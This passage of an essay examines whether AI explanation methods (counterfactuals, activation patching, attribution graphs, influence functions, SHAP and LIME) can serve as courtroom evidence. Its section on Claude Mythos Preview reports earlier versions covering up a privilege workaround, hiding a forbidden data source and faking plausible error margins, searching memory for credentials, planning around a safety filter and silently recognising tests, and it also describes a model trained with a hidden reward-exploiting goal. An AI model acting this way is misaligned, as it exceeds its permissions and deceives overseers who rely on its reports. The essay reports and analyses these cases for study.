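Huang and Grote therefore propose that people choose their own counterfactuals and submit several of them. Behm could ask about his test result and then about his race, which would make it harder for an employer to avoid the issue with a true but irrelevant answer about work experience. The number of queries has to be limited, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. Since applicants may not know what to ask, Huang and Grote also suggest that case workers who understand the model and the law help them choose questions. They admit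 that this would be expensive, and low cost was one of the main attractions of counterfactuals.

### Counterfactuals and the five requirements

Of the five requirements for assigning responsibility, counterfactuals do best on identifying a cause in the particular case. They are also easy to check, provided the company keeps a copy of the model it used, as Wachter and colleagues recommend. The company can still mislead people by choosing which true counterfactual to report. Letting applicants choose their own queries partly solves this problem.

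The norm for judging a decision has to come from outside the counterfactual explanation. "A white man would have got the interview" is damaging because the law forbids employers to decide by race or sex, whereas saying that an applicant with another year of experience would have got it doesn't imply that anyone did wrong. Neither explanation connects the result to a choice that the employer or the developer made.

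The main limitation is the foil, the case with which the actual one is compared. Wachter and colleagues' formula holds the model fixed and varies the applicant's data, so it compares the applicant with a different applicant. A court usually wants to compare the bank with one that had behaved properly. An expert can make that comparison by keeping the applicant's data fixed and changing what the bank did, as in the earlier case of the woman whose file would have gone to a loan officer under the lender's previous limit.

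## Circuit analysis and evidence from inside the model

A loan applicant can learn from a counterfactual explanation that she would have got the loan without her three missed payments, but not how the model got from the payments to the refusal. Researchers who analyse circuits try to find the steps in between. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes this as asking how a system works inside instead of why it produced an output. Lawyers mostly ask why, but they may also need to ask how if the inputs and outputs do not settle a dispute, such as whether a hiring model inferred applicants' ages from other data or whether a chatbot had some internal sign that its answer was false.

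### Activation patching

Activation patching, one of the interventions researchers use to find circuits, copies a component's activity from one run of the model into another. Researchers write two prompts that differ in one respect, called "clean" and "corrupted", and run the model on both. They then rerun the corrupted prompt, but overwrite one component's activations with those from the clean run. If the output moves towards the clean result, the component carries some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

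Before a language model picks its next word, it gives every candidate word a score, called a logit. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends measuring the effect of a patch by the difference between two logits, such as the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome".

Suppose a lender has a language model read applications and answer "refuse" or "approve". The clean prompt describes an applicant with three missed payments, and the corrupted prompt is the same except that she has missed none. Let Δ be the score for "refuse" minus the score for "approve". *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, uses a formula that turns the result into a fraction:

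effect = (Δ patched − Δ corrupted) / (Δ clean − Δ corrupted)

An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it restored the whole difference. With some invented figures:

| Run | Δ | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 3 | |
| Corrupted prompt | −1 | |
| Corrupted prompt with component A from the clean run | 2 | 0.75 |
| Corrupted prompt with component B from the clean run | −0.8 | 0.05 |

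Patching component A is enough to turn the approval into a refusal, while patching component B has almost no effect. The effects of different components need not add up to 1, so the 0.75 is not A's share of the refusal.

The clean prompt provides the fact, and the corrupted prompt provides the foil. The comparison excludes whatever the two runs have in common, much as Lipton's difference condition requires. A component that detects that the text is a loan application may be essential to the refusal, but it does the same thing in both runs, so patching it has no effect. If the expert had changed the applicant's income instead of her missed payments, the test might have identified other components, and both results could be right. An expert's report should therefore include both prompts.

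The direction of the patch also affects what the experiment tests. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes denoising, which copies clean activations into the corrupted run to see what restores the behaviour, from noising, which copies corrupted activations into the clean run to see what breaks it. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for such experiments, treats denoising as a test of sufficiency and noising as a test of necessity.

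The two tests can disagree for the same reason that the but-for test fails when two fires merge. Suppose two components both detect missed payments, and either is enough for a refusal. If an expert noises one of them, the other still produces the refusal, so neither seems to matter. Yet denoising either one fully restores the refusal. If the refusal needs both components, noising either one removes it, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. An expert who ran only one test could therefore report in good faith that a component played no part when it did.

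An opposing expert could also challenge how the patch was made. *reward-lens* warns that patching can put a network into states that do not arise in normal use, especially when researchers replace a component's activity with zeros. The result may then show how a damaged model behaves rather than how the working model reached its decision. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* found that results are sensitive to such choices, and favors corrupted prompts that read like ordinary ones.

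### Building an attribution graph

Anyone who uses patching has to choose which components to test, because a large model has too many to try every combination. Anthropic's researchers developed attribution graphs partly to help with that choice. An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps that led from one prompt to one output.

Individual neurons are poor units for such a diagram because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore trained a second network to imitate the layers that contain the original model's neurons. Its units are called features, and only a few are active at a time. Researchers name a feature after reading the texts that activate it most, so one that responds to mentions of Texas is called "Texas". For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, the second network had 30 million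 features.

Substituting these features for the original neurons gives a replacement model. The best one for a small test model chose the same next word as the original for only 50% of the test prompts. To study a particular prompt, the researchers correct the replacement's errors at each layer and copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

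In the corrected model, the influence of feature *s* on a later feature *t* is a simple product,

*A*(*s*→*t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s*→*t*),

where *a*(*s*) is how active *s* is and *w*(*s*→*t*) is the strength of the connection on this prompt. The input to *t* is the sum of all such contributions. For example, a feature that makes the model say "Austin" might receive 4 from "Texas", 3 from "capital", 1 from "Dallas" and 2 from the corrections. A typical graph is too large to read, so the researchers remove the least influential nodes. This usually cuts their number to a tenth and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. They then group similar features by hand.

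The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which influence later features but have no inputs of their own, so nobody can label them or trace them back. In the Austin example, a fifth of the input would come from an unknown source. The problem was much worse for a request for malware disguised by scrambled spelling. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace what had led the model to refuse. This is a serious weakness for incident investigators, because accidents and misuse often involve unusual inputs.

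Copying the attention patterns can also leave steps that depend on attention out of the graph. In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the model correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to features on the letter B but omitted the step in which the model identified 1945 as correct.

The corrected replacement and the original may reach the same output in different ways. The researchers therefore suppress or boost the features in question in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed one path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" and another directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones,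 the model answered "Sacramento".

Such checks support the main steps of a graph better than its details. In the test model, Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between the influence the graph predicted one feature would have on another and the effect they measured. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after an intervention but much worse many layers later.

### Why a model invented a citation

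Lindsey and colleagues used the method to investigate why Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false answer about one researcher but declined to answer about another. When they asked it to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he did not write. It replied that it could not confidently name one when they asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors.

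"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" traces a model's answers to questions about which sport a person plays. When asked about "Michael Batkin", the model replied that it had no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features produced this reply. These features seem to be active by default in any conversation with a user, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model replied "basketball".

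To test this, the researchers boosted the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, and the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features in the Jordan question, the model sometimes replied as if it were unsure.

In the Karpathy question, some "known answer" features were weakly active, although the model did not have the answer. They inhibited the "can't answer" features, and the model guessed. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The most likely explanation is that Karpathy's name was familiar enough to turn off the default reply, while Batson's was not.

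This contrastive explanation is good but incomplete. The circuit suggests that boosting the "unfamiliar name" features would make the model decline the question about Jordan, but it did not. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

A developer could use the finding to design a test that asks the model for details it is unlikely to know about famous people. A developer that read the study and skipped such tests would have trouble arguing later that false statements about famous people were unforeseeable.

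### A success rate of about a quarter

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. When the method fails, an investigator can't move on to another prompt as a scientist can, because the investigator has to explain the one that preceded the harm.

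In a medical example, the graph partly explained the model's answer. The model read about a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and suggested asking him about chest pain. The graph contained features for heart failure and for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Asking about chest pain is a good way to tell the two apart, but the researchers could not determine from the graph whether the model chose the question for that reason. If a patient sued over advice like this, the hospital and the patient would probably disagree about why the model gave it.

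### More than one circuit can fit

Even if the method produces a clear circuit, another expert might find a different one that fits just as well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts in networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. In one case, they trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

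There are several ways to compute XOR. One procedure checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and returns 1 if either is true. Both give the right result for all four input pairs, but only the first procedure has a step that checks whether both inputs are 1.

Méloux and colleagues found that several different parts of the network could each reproduce its behaviour perfectly, and that a single part could have several consistent interpretations. When they started from a procedure and looked for it in the network, more than one procedure got a perfect score on the standard causal test, and the same procedure fitted more than one part.

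Some of this may be redundancy. Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms working in parallel on almost every prompt, so two circuits can both be real. Redundancy is a less convincing explanation when two experts assign incompatible meanings to the same neurons.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts the model's behaviour and helps people control it. That is usually enough for an engineer, but in a legal dispute it depends on the claim. Two accurate circuits should give the same answer about whether an applicant would have got the job with a later date of birth, and anyone can check that answer by rerunning the model. They might differ on whether the model inferred her age along the way, because one expert's circuit might contain a step for age and another's might not. Nobody has shown that this happens in a real hiring model, but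 a large network has too many circuits to rule it out by listing them all.

### The methods in 2026

In their November 2026 survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues ask whether understanding how models work makes the models safer. They consider it unclear whether current methods are good enough to deal with failures that ordinary testing misses. One known problem they list is that features can change when researchers retrain the feature-finding network from a different random seed. An expert who relied on a feature that disappeared on a second run would have the same problem as a lender whose ranking of reasons depends on the seed. They also propose a common framework for evaluating claims about mechanisms, and warn that partial understanding can create false confidence.

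*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes the usual procedure as a cycle in which researchers divide the network into parts, guess what each part does and test the guess. Sawant and Krejčí stress that finding information inside a model does not explain how the model uses it. For example, an expert might train a simple classifier to predict applicants' ages from the activity in one layer of a hiring model. If the classifier succeeds, the layer contains information about age. To show that the model used this information, the expert would have to change it, for instance by patching, and see whether the decisions change.

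### Signs of concealment in Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic applied several of these tools to Claude Mythos Preview and described the results in the model's system card, the report a developer publishes about its tests of a model. The researchers used features, steering (boosting or suppressing features), and an activation verbalizer, the kind of tool that put Mythos 5's activations into English.

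They examined two cases from the company's internal use of earlier versions in which the model covered up something it should not have done. In one, it lacked permission to edit some files and found a way to insert code that would run with extra privileges. It called the approach "sneaky" and wrote the code to remove itself afterwards, with a comment saying that this would keep later file comparisons clean. Features for strategic manipulation and for concealed or deceptive actions were active as it did so. The verbalizer described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection".

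In the other case, staff had told the model not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. It wrote too broad a search query and saw the answer by accident. It then submitted that figure without disclosing where it came from, and widened the margin of error so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for avoiding suspicion were active while it did this.

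Anthropic did not observe such cover-ups in the final version. The company was also fairly confident that the model misbehaved because it was trying to complete users' tasks by unwanted means, not because it had a hidden goal of its own. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports this, but also describes the model as knowing that it was breaking the rules, doing so anyway and lying about it.

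### From an active feature to a state of mind

The argument for such a description is that a feature associated with concealment was active, so the model represented its action as concealment. The model then performed the action, so, on this argument, it knew what it was doing and meant to do it. A lawyer could use a private note in a similar argument that a person had concealed something.

The first weak point is the label, which researchers assign to a feature after looking at examples. Ameisen and colleagues made numerous mistakes even when labelling features for simple addition, where they could check each feature against every possible problem. They expect labelling to be much harder for features that distinguish shades of refusal. The differences between "concealment", "tidying up" and "security-sensitive code" are just as subtle.

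A correctly labelled feature may also be active because the model recognises a concept rather than because it intends to act on it. Code that erases its own traces is an example of concealment no matter who wrote it, so the same feature might well be active if the model were reviewing someone else's code. When Anthropic monitored features during training, it had to discard cases in which a feature was active only because the model was reading about a concept or writing fiction.

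Even if the feature concerned the model's own action, it may not have promoted that action. In another episode, the model searched a running program's memory for login credentials while a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. Suppressing the feature made the model carry on with the task by ordinary means. Boosting it also reduced the searching, because the model more often stopped and refused. Anthropic thinks that at low strength the feature makes a forbidden idea more prominent, and at high strength it triggers something like guilt. An observer who saw only that the feature was active could not have told whether it was encouraging or restraining the search. Anthropic describes no such experiments for the two cover-ups.

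The tools can also give conflicting results. When a safety filter stopped the model from adding a dangerous setting to a script, the model planned a way around the filter. Features for secrecy and policy violation were active, but the verbalizer's output described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interprets this to mean that the model registered that it was getting around a check but did not regard this as wrong. Criminal law often draws a similar distinction between knowing what one is doing and knowing that it is wrong. The verbalizer can invent details, so Anthropic trusts its output mainly when the same idea recurs.

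Philosophers raise a more basic objection. Williams and colleagues note that deceiving someone normally means intentionally causing a false belief, and it is controversial whether any current model has intentions. They add that believing a house is on fire is different from intending to set it on fire, though both involve the idea of a house on fire. A feature for concealment could likewise be part of a belief, an intention, a suspicion or a passing association. To establish that a state is a belief, researchers would at least have to show that the model uses it as one. Some philosophers also think that a state can meet the conditions for belief to varying degrees.

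In both cover-ups, the strongest evidence is probably what the model wrote and did. When the model writes that a margin of error should be "tight but not implausibly tight", the purpose is clear to any reader. The internal findings are consistent with the text and make an innocent reading less likely. They support the claim that the model represented its action as concealment, but not that it had a guilty mind in the sense a criminal court would require.

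Internal evidence might also help show that an action was accidental. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the broad database query, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had not meant to find the answer. But the absence of a feature is weak evidence of innocence, because the set of features being checked may lack the relevant one. In a different episode, the verbalizer repeatedly mentioned a grader while no grader feature appeared, and Anthropic suspected that its set of features was too small to include one.

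### Why the model's state is not its developer's

Even if researchers proved that Mythos Preview had intended to conceal what it did, no court could hold the model liable for that intention, because it is not a legal person. In these two cases the model was working for Anthropic's own staff, so treating its knowledge as the company's would lead to the odd result that Anthropic knew what the model was hiding from it.

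Once its employees had read these transcripts, though, Anthropic knew that some versions of the model covered up misconduct. If it had released one of those versions unchanged and the model had then hidden a mistake from a customer, the customer could have used the system card as useful evidence without settling whether the model had a mind.

Internal evidence can also affect how far a developer may rely on its own tests. In Anthropic's simulated test conversations, the model showed signs of recognising a test in 7.6% of its turns, and in most of these it did not say so. Such signs appeared in only seven of about 2,700 sampled turns from ordinary internal use. When researchers suppressed the related internal activity in an earlier version of the model, it behaved moderately worse, mainly by cooperating more with people who wanted to misuse it. A developer that learns this has a reason to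 discount good test results, and a claimant could question a decision to rely on them anyway.

### From a mechanism to a design choice

Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* explains that models learn their own strategies in training and that developers do not understand most of them. For example, nobody at Anthropic wrote a rule that familiar names should turn off the "can't answer" features. A circuit may show which strategy a model used, but holding a developer responsible usually also requires finding out what in the training produced the strategy, who decided on that training and what they knew about the risk.

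Lindsey and colleagues could take the first of these steps with a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. Its trainers first trained it on documents about quirks in the scoring systems that developers use in training, such as a supposed preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting some of these quirks but not others. They had rewarded it for recommending chocolate, and in the graph this habit depended mostly on ordinary recipe features. Another quirk, which they had never rewarded it for exploiting, involved adding a verse about the poem it had just written. This behaviour depended much more on features for the quirks themselves, and suppressing those features cut its probability from about 48% to 12%.

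If these behaviours had caused harm, the distinction could matter in court, because a developer should expect behaviour it rewarded directly but may not have foreseen how the model would generalise. In this experiment, though, the researchers knew in advance about the training and what to look for.

Anthropic had more trouble with Mythos Preview. It had two versions of the model continue transcripts of misconduct from just before the bad action. One version had only learned to predict text, and the other had been through all the later training. The later version cheated on tasks and did more than the user had asked clearly more often, while concealment and destructive actions were slightly less common. This suggests that later training contributed to the cheating but did not create the tendency to conceal, although the transcripts may have prompted the earlier version to misbehave.

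The researchers could not attribute these changes to particular internal features, partly because a feature's effect often changed during training. In some cases they succeeded with a much simpler method, searching the training data for key phrases and commands from the bad behaviour. These searches found examples that had specifically reinforced it.

### Tracing an output to its training data

Training-data attribution methods link a model's behaviour to the examples it learned from. Barez and colleagues cover several. One searches the training data for passages that match an output word for word, which would suit a dispute about memorised song lyrics. Another retrains the model on different selections of data and compares the results. This comes closest to the comparison a court would want, but it is very expensive for a large model.

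Influence functions try to estimate the result without retraining. Let *θ* be the trained weights, *q*(*θ*) the output in question and *L*(*z*, *θ*) the model's error on a training example *z*. The influence of *z* on the output is

*I*(*z*) = −∇*q*(*θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*),

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the weights, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error. The last factor shows how the example pulls on the weights, *H*⁻¹ translates the pull into a movement, and the first factor shows how this movement changes the output. Removing one of *n* examples changes the output by about −*I*(*z*)/*n*.

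A model with a single weight might give everyone the same chance of default. If it learned from 100 borrowers, 25 of whom defaulted, it predicts 25%. With the usual squared error, the influence of one defaulter is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Removing that person should therefore lower the prediction by 0.75/100, or 0.75 percentage points, to 24.25%. Retraining on the other 99 gives 24.24%, so the estimate is very close.

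The estimate is much less accurate for a large group. Adding up the influences of all 25 defaulters gives an estimate that removing them would lower the prediction to 6.25%, when the true result is zero. This error matters because developers usually decide whether to buy a dataset or filter out a type of document, rather than whether to include one example. In a large network, *H* is also too big to compute exactly, and training usually stops before the weights reach the minimum that the formula assumes, so researchers have to use approximations.

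Omissions are harder still because the relevant data is missing, as with the pedestrian detector trained on too few night-time images. An expert could estimate the effect of adding more, but would first have to establish which images a careful developer would have collected.

Even a perfect method for tracing a model's outputs to its training data would identify only the data. If it traced a chatbot's false accusation to a batch of gossip sites, a claimant would still need the purchase records, the filtering rules and the emails in which someone approved the batch or warned against it. The method's main value in a lawsuit may be in helping the claimant identify which records to request.

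### Internal evidence and the five requirements

Activation patching makes the foil unusually clear because the expert has to write it as a prompt. But like a counterfactual explanation, it changes the input rather than the developer's conduct. Anthropic's comparison of an earlier and a later version of its model comes closer to what a court needs, because the developer's training accounts for the difference between the two versions.

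Interventions can also provide good evidence of what caused a particular decision. Rerunning the model on a changed input takes less work, so circuit analysis is worthwhile mainly when the dispute is about a step between input and output, such as the model inferring a person's age.

Circuit analysis, like counterfactuals, doesn't supply the norm for judging an action. Even a feature labelled "policy violation" only reflects what the model associates with the action. The model can be wrong about the policy, and the policy can be more or less strict than the law.

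Training data are more useful than circuits for tracing an AI's decision to a human choice, and a company's own records are more useful than either. Usually only the developer has access to all three.

Circuit evidence is weakest on reliability. An expert witness who presents a circuit should expect questions about its error nodes, the strength of the interventions, and other circuits that might explain the same behavior.

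## Explanations as evidence when the parties disagree

An engineer debugging a credit model wants the most accurate explanation available, but a lender being sued by a rejected applicant wants one that helps it win. The lender usually also holds the model and chooses the explanation method and its parameters, while the applicant sees only the result.

### The argument against an opponent's explanations

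In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that post hoc explanations of individual decisions can be useful in cooperative settings such as debugging, where everyone wants the same thing. They argue that such explanations are pointless or even harmful in adversarial settings, such as a dispute over a loan.

The argument's premise is that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. Different explanation methods give different plausible answers, and nothing in the mathematics makes one of them correct. The company can therefore choose the method, its settings, the reference data it compares the applicant with, and the model itself.

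Experiments on small datasets showed how much these choices matter. For one person in an income dataset, SHAP gave a large score to the first of 12 features, while a method based on counterfactuals gave its largest score to the ninth. On German credit data, a common type of model had more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each applicant. In an artificial example with two population groups, changing the reference data from one group to everybody moved almost all of the attribution from one feature to another.

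The choice of model is the hardest choice for an opponent to challenge. On a diabetes dataset, two types of model agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction differently depending on which model made it. A company that picks one of two equally accurate models therefore also picks an explanation, and it can do so without dishonest intent. An owner can also deliberately make a model's explanations look innocent.

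People learn to trust a human expert by checking the expert's explanations over many years. But a refused applicant usually gets one letter from a company that may never deal with her again, so the company has less to lose if the letter is misleading.

### How far the argument holds

The experiments don't establish that there is no true reason for a decision. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that the methods measure different aspects of a model, so some of the conflicting explanations answer different questions. Once a court has settled on a question, there may be only one answer. If the question is whether the lender's model would have approved the applicant without her missed payments, either side's expert will get the same result from the same model. The company has much more freedom to choose an explanation when the law requires something vaguer, such as the "main reasons".

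Explanations also worked better in the Trivago case than we would expect from the argument, because each side had an expert who understood what the other side had measured. Few loan applicants can afford to hire such an expert.

Later research has mostly supported the technical part of the argument. Caraker and colleagues' proof about correlated inputs shows that some of the ambiguity is unavoidable. Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, likewise find that no explanation method is clearly better than the others, and warn that legal duties to explain could become a "box-ticking" exercise. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment has since ruled out invented explanations in Europe, but companies can still choose among several accurate ones.

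### How often the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work, and 21 said they had often run into disagreements between methods. Nearly all of them thought the raw scores from different methods were not comparable. They cared more about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each feature counted for or against the decision. One had seen an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial and another in which it counted against the denial.

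The researchers turned these complaints into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top *k* features that explanations *A* and *B* have in common:

feature agreement = |top*ₖ*(*A*) ∩ top*ₖ*(*B*)| / *k*

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. Suppose one method ranks an applicant's missed payments first, her debts second and her income third, while another ranks debts first, missed payments second and postcode third. Feature agreement is 2/3, but rank agreement is 0. A lender that had to name one main reason would name missed payments if it used the first method and debts if it used the second.

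Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. One of their models was a neural network that used seven facts about criminal defendants. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of these facts were negatively correlated for several defendants, meaning that facts ranked higher by one method tended to be ranked lower by the other. The researchers had increased the number of samples until the scores settled, so careless sampling doesn't explain the disagreement. On news articles, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs.

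Some methods that work in similar ways agreed closely. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP, which both hide regions of the image and measure how the output changes, shared 95% of their top regions. On the defendants' data, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, but both consistently disagreed with Integrated Gradients. An expert who testifies that three methods agree should therefore be asked whether those methods work in similar ways.

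In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners compared pairs of explanations and said which they would rely on if the two disagreed. They often preferred a method for its theory or its publication date (33%), or because its explanation matched their intuition (32%). The paper also reports that 86% of respondents had no principled way to resolve disagreements in their work, but that figure rests on only 14 people. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no answer and two suggested measuring faithfulness. Relying on intuition would be a serious problem in court, because an expert who prefers the explanation that seems more plausible is assuming that the model reasons plausibly, which may be the point in dispute.

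*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often, with developers controlling how much disagreement remains. This makes agreement weaker evidence that an explanation is right. Even similar explanations can differ in quality. Jin and colleagues show a photograph for which LIME and SHAP select largely the same regions, yet small additions to SHAP's selection change the model's prediction less often than small additions to LIME's.

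### What an American court asks of an expert

In American federal courts, a judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side that offers the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, and applies reliable methods reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested several factors for judging a method's reliability: testing, peer review, the error rate, the standards that control the method's use, and its acceptance among scientists. Judges apply these factors flexibly, so testimony can be admissible even if its method does badly on one of them.

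An attribution method can pass tests for one kind of claim and fail them for another, so it matters what the expert wants to prove. Randomisation checks can show that a heat map depends on what the model learned. But an expert might also infer from a positive SHAP score for income that a higher income would have helped the applicant, and that kind of inference did about as well as guessing in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments. Claims about circuits are easier to test. If an expert says that certain components carry information about an applicant's age, the other side can suppress them and see whether the decisions change.

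Neither kind of explanation has a known error rate for disputed decisions, because researchers can count errors only where they already know the right answer. Anthropic's researchers got satisfying insight from their attribution graphs for about a quarter of prompts, but nobody knows how many of those graphs are wrong.

Both kinds of explanation lack settled standards. Experts have no agreed baseline for explaining a refused loan, and half of the practitioners who told Krishna and colleagues how they resolved disagreements between explanations used their own rules. Researchers who build circuits choose the contrasting prompt, decide how much of the graph to remove, and group features by hand, so two careful experts could present different diagrams of the same decision.

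Peer-reviewed papers on SHAP and LIME are easy to find, and many engineers use both methods. A judge should still ask what engineers use them for, since a method good enough for finding bugs may not be good enough for proving why a model refused someone. Circuit methods are newer, and the doubts in Barez and colleagues' survey would make it harder to show that scientists accept these methods.

The expert's conclusion also has to follow from the data. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed judges to exclude an opinion when the gap between it and the data is too great. An expert who finds an active feature labelled "concealment" and concludes that the model meant to deceive someone would probably face this objection. She would be safer testifying only that the model's answer changed from refusal to approval when she removed the missed payments. The other side can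 repeat that test in minutes.

### The stalled Rule 707

An expert who relies on an AI system's output has to satisfy Rule 702, but a party might offer the output alone, or through a technician who knows only how to operate the system. Proposed Rule 707 is meant to cover these cases. The original text, quoted in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert.

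Most commenters on the proposal found that term too broad, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts the rules. In May 2026 the committee rewrote the proposal to cover only AI. The new draft ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but lets a judge accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

The committee did not put this draft forward for adoption or for another round of comments. Maya Williams's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (Proskauer, 2026) reports that the committee above it also declined to act in June and sent the rule back for further study. It adds that the Justice Department believed Rule 702 already covered AI evidence. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck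 In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The drafting committee scheduled a symposium for October to consider whether the rule is necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*.

The committee's draft note is still a useful guide to how judges might treat a system that nobody can explain. Under the note, the court should find in most such cases that the party relying on the system has not shown it to be reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert describe how the system was trained and by producing validation studies that show a low error rate. The judge should also consider whether the training data represent the population in the case, what records the system keeps, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators can access the system.

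The draft defines AI as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, so it might not cover a program that only calculates Shapley values. It could more easily cover a tool like the one that translated Mythos 5's activations into English. A company that wanted to show a jury those descriptions without an expert would have to prove them reliable, which would be difficult because they can include made-up details.

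### Who can examine the model

What an outside expert can establish depends on how much the company hands over.

| What the expert has | What the expert can do | What the expert still cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Past decisions and explanations | Look for contradictions, or train a stand-in model, as the regulator's expert did in the Trivago case | Rerun the disputed decision |
| Permission to query the model | Change inputs, compare groups, and calculate attributions with a different baseline | Look for circuits |
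| The weights | Calculate gradients and look for circuits | Find out what different training would have produced |
| Training data, code and company records | Retrain the model, and find out who made which choices | Recover records that nobody kept |

Bordt and colleagues suggest that individuals could pool the decisions and explanations they have received, which would give them some of the benefits of querying the model.

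In the most limited form of querying that Bordt and colleagues describe, the company runs each query privately and sends back the answer. The expert then has to trust that the answers come from the model that made the decision. She can partly check this by submitting old applications whose outcomes she knows. If a deterministic model gives answers that differ from those outcomes, the company has probably changed the model or the way it processes applications. Even if the answers match, the model may still differ from the original on other cases.

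Bordt and colleagues treat the developer and the user of a system as one party, on the grounds that their interests typically align. Those interests often conflict once someone claims damages. An employer that bought hiring software may have to explain a rejection with only a score, a manual and whatever explanation the software displays. The provider wrote the software that generates this explanation, and would rather the fault lay with the employer's settings than with its own training data. If the provider has since replaced the model, the employer may be unable to rerun the decision. A careful employer would therefore use the contract to require the provider to keep old versions and let an independent expert test them.

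Courts can compel some access. European law provides for disclosure in product liability cases and limits trade secrecy claims, and American courts can let an opposing expert inspect a model under an order that restricts who else may see it. But an applicant usually has to sue and pay for the expert before any of this helps her.

### Possible remedies

A regulator could prescribe the explanation method, the baseline and the number of samples in advance, so that a lender could not try ten methods and send the applicant the result it liked best. The lender would still choose the model, though, and the prescribed method might not explain what an applicant wants to know. For example, if the baseline had to be the average applicant, the explanation would be of little use to someone who wanted to know how she differed from people who narrowly passed.

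A stability guarantee bounds how often a prediction would change if more inputs were added to its explanation. By Jin and colleagues' formula, if 59 random additions all leave the prediction unchanged, an expert can say with 95% confidence that at most 5% of such additions would change it. This differs from the error rate that courts consider under *Daubert*, although the two are easy to confuse. The model would refuse the earlier applicant either for high debt and short employment together or for her postcode alone. An explanation that named only debt and employment would be perfectly stable, because adding the postcode would still produce a refusal, but it would omit the input that the lender is not allowed to use. Another problem is that some older guarantees apply to a smoothed version of the model instead of the one that made the decision.

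A judge can also appoint a neutral expert, as the Vienna court did in the Dun & Bradstreet case. The expert has no reason to favour the company, but still has to choose an explanation method. Bordt and colleagues argue that even an examiner with the source code and training data could verify only that the company had implemented its method properly, not that another method was more correct.

Bordt and colleagues therefore recommend that an examiner who can query the model ignore the company's explanations and look for problems herself, for instance by comparing approval rates between groups on data she chooses. They call the explanations useless once she can query the model. That is too strong, because for the applicant with the flagged postcode, a Shapley value revealed something that a simple change to her application did not. But they accept that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation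 methods, and insist only that the examiner, not the company, design and run them, which is good advice for any expert witness. They also admit that researchers don't yet know which legally relevant facts an examiner can establish through queries alone.

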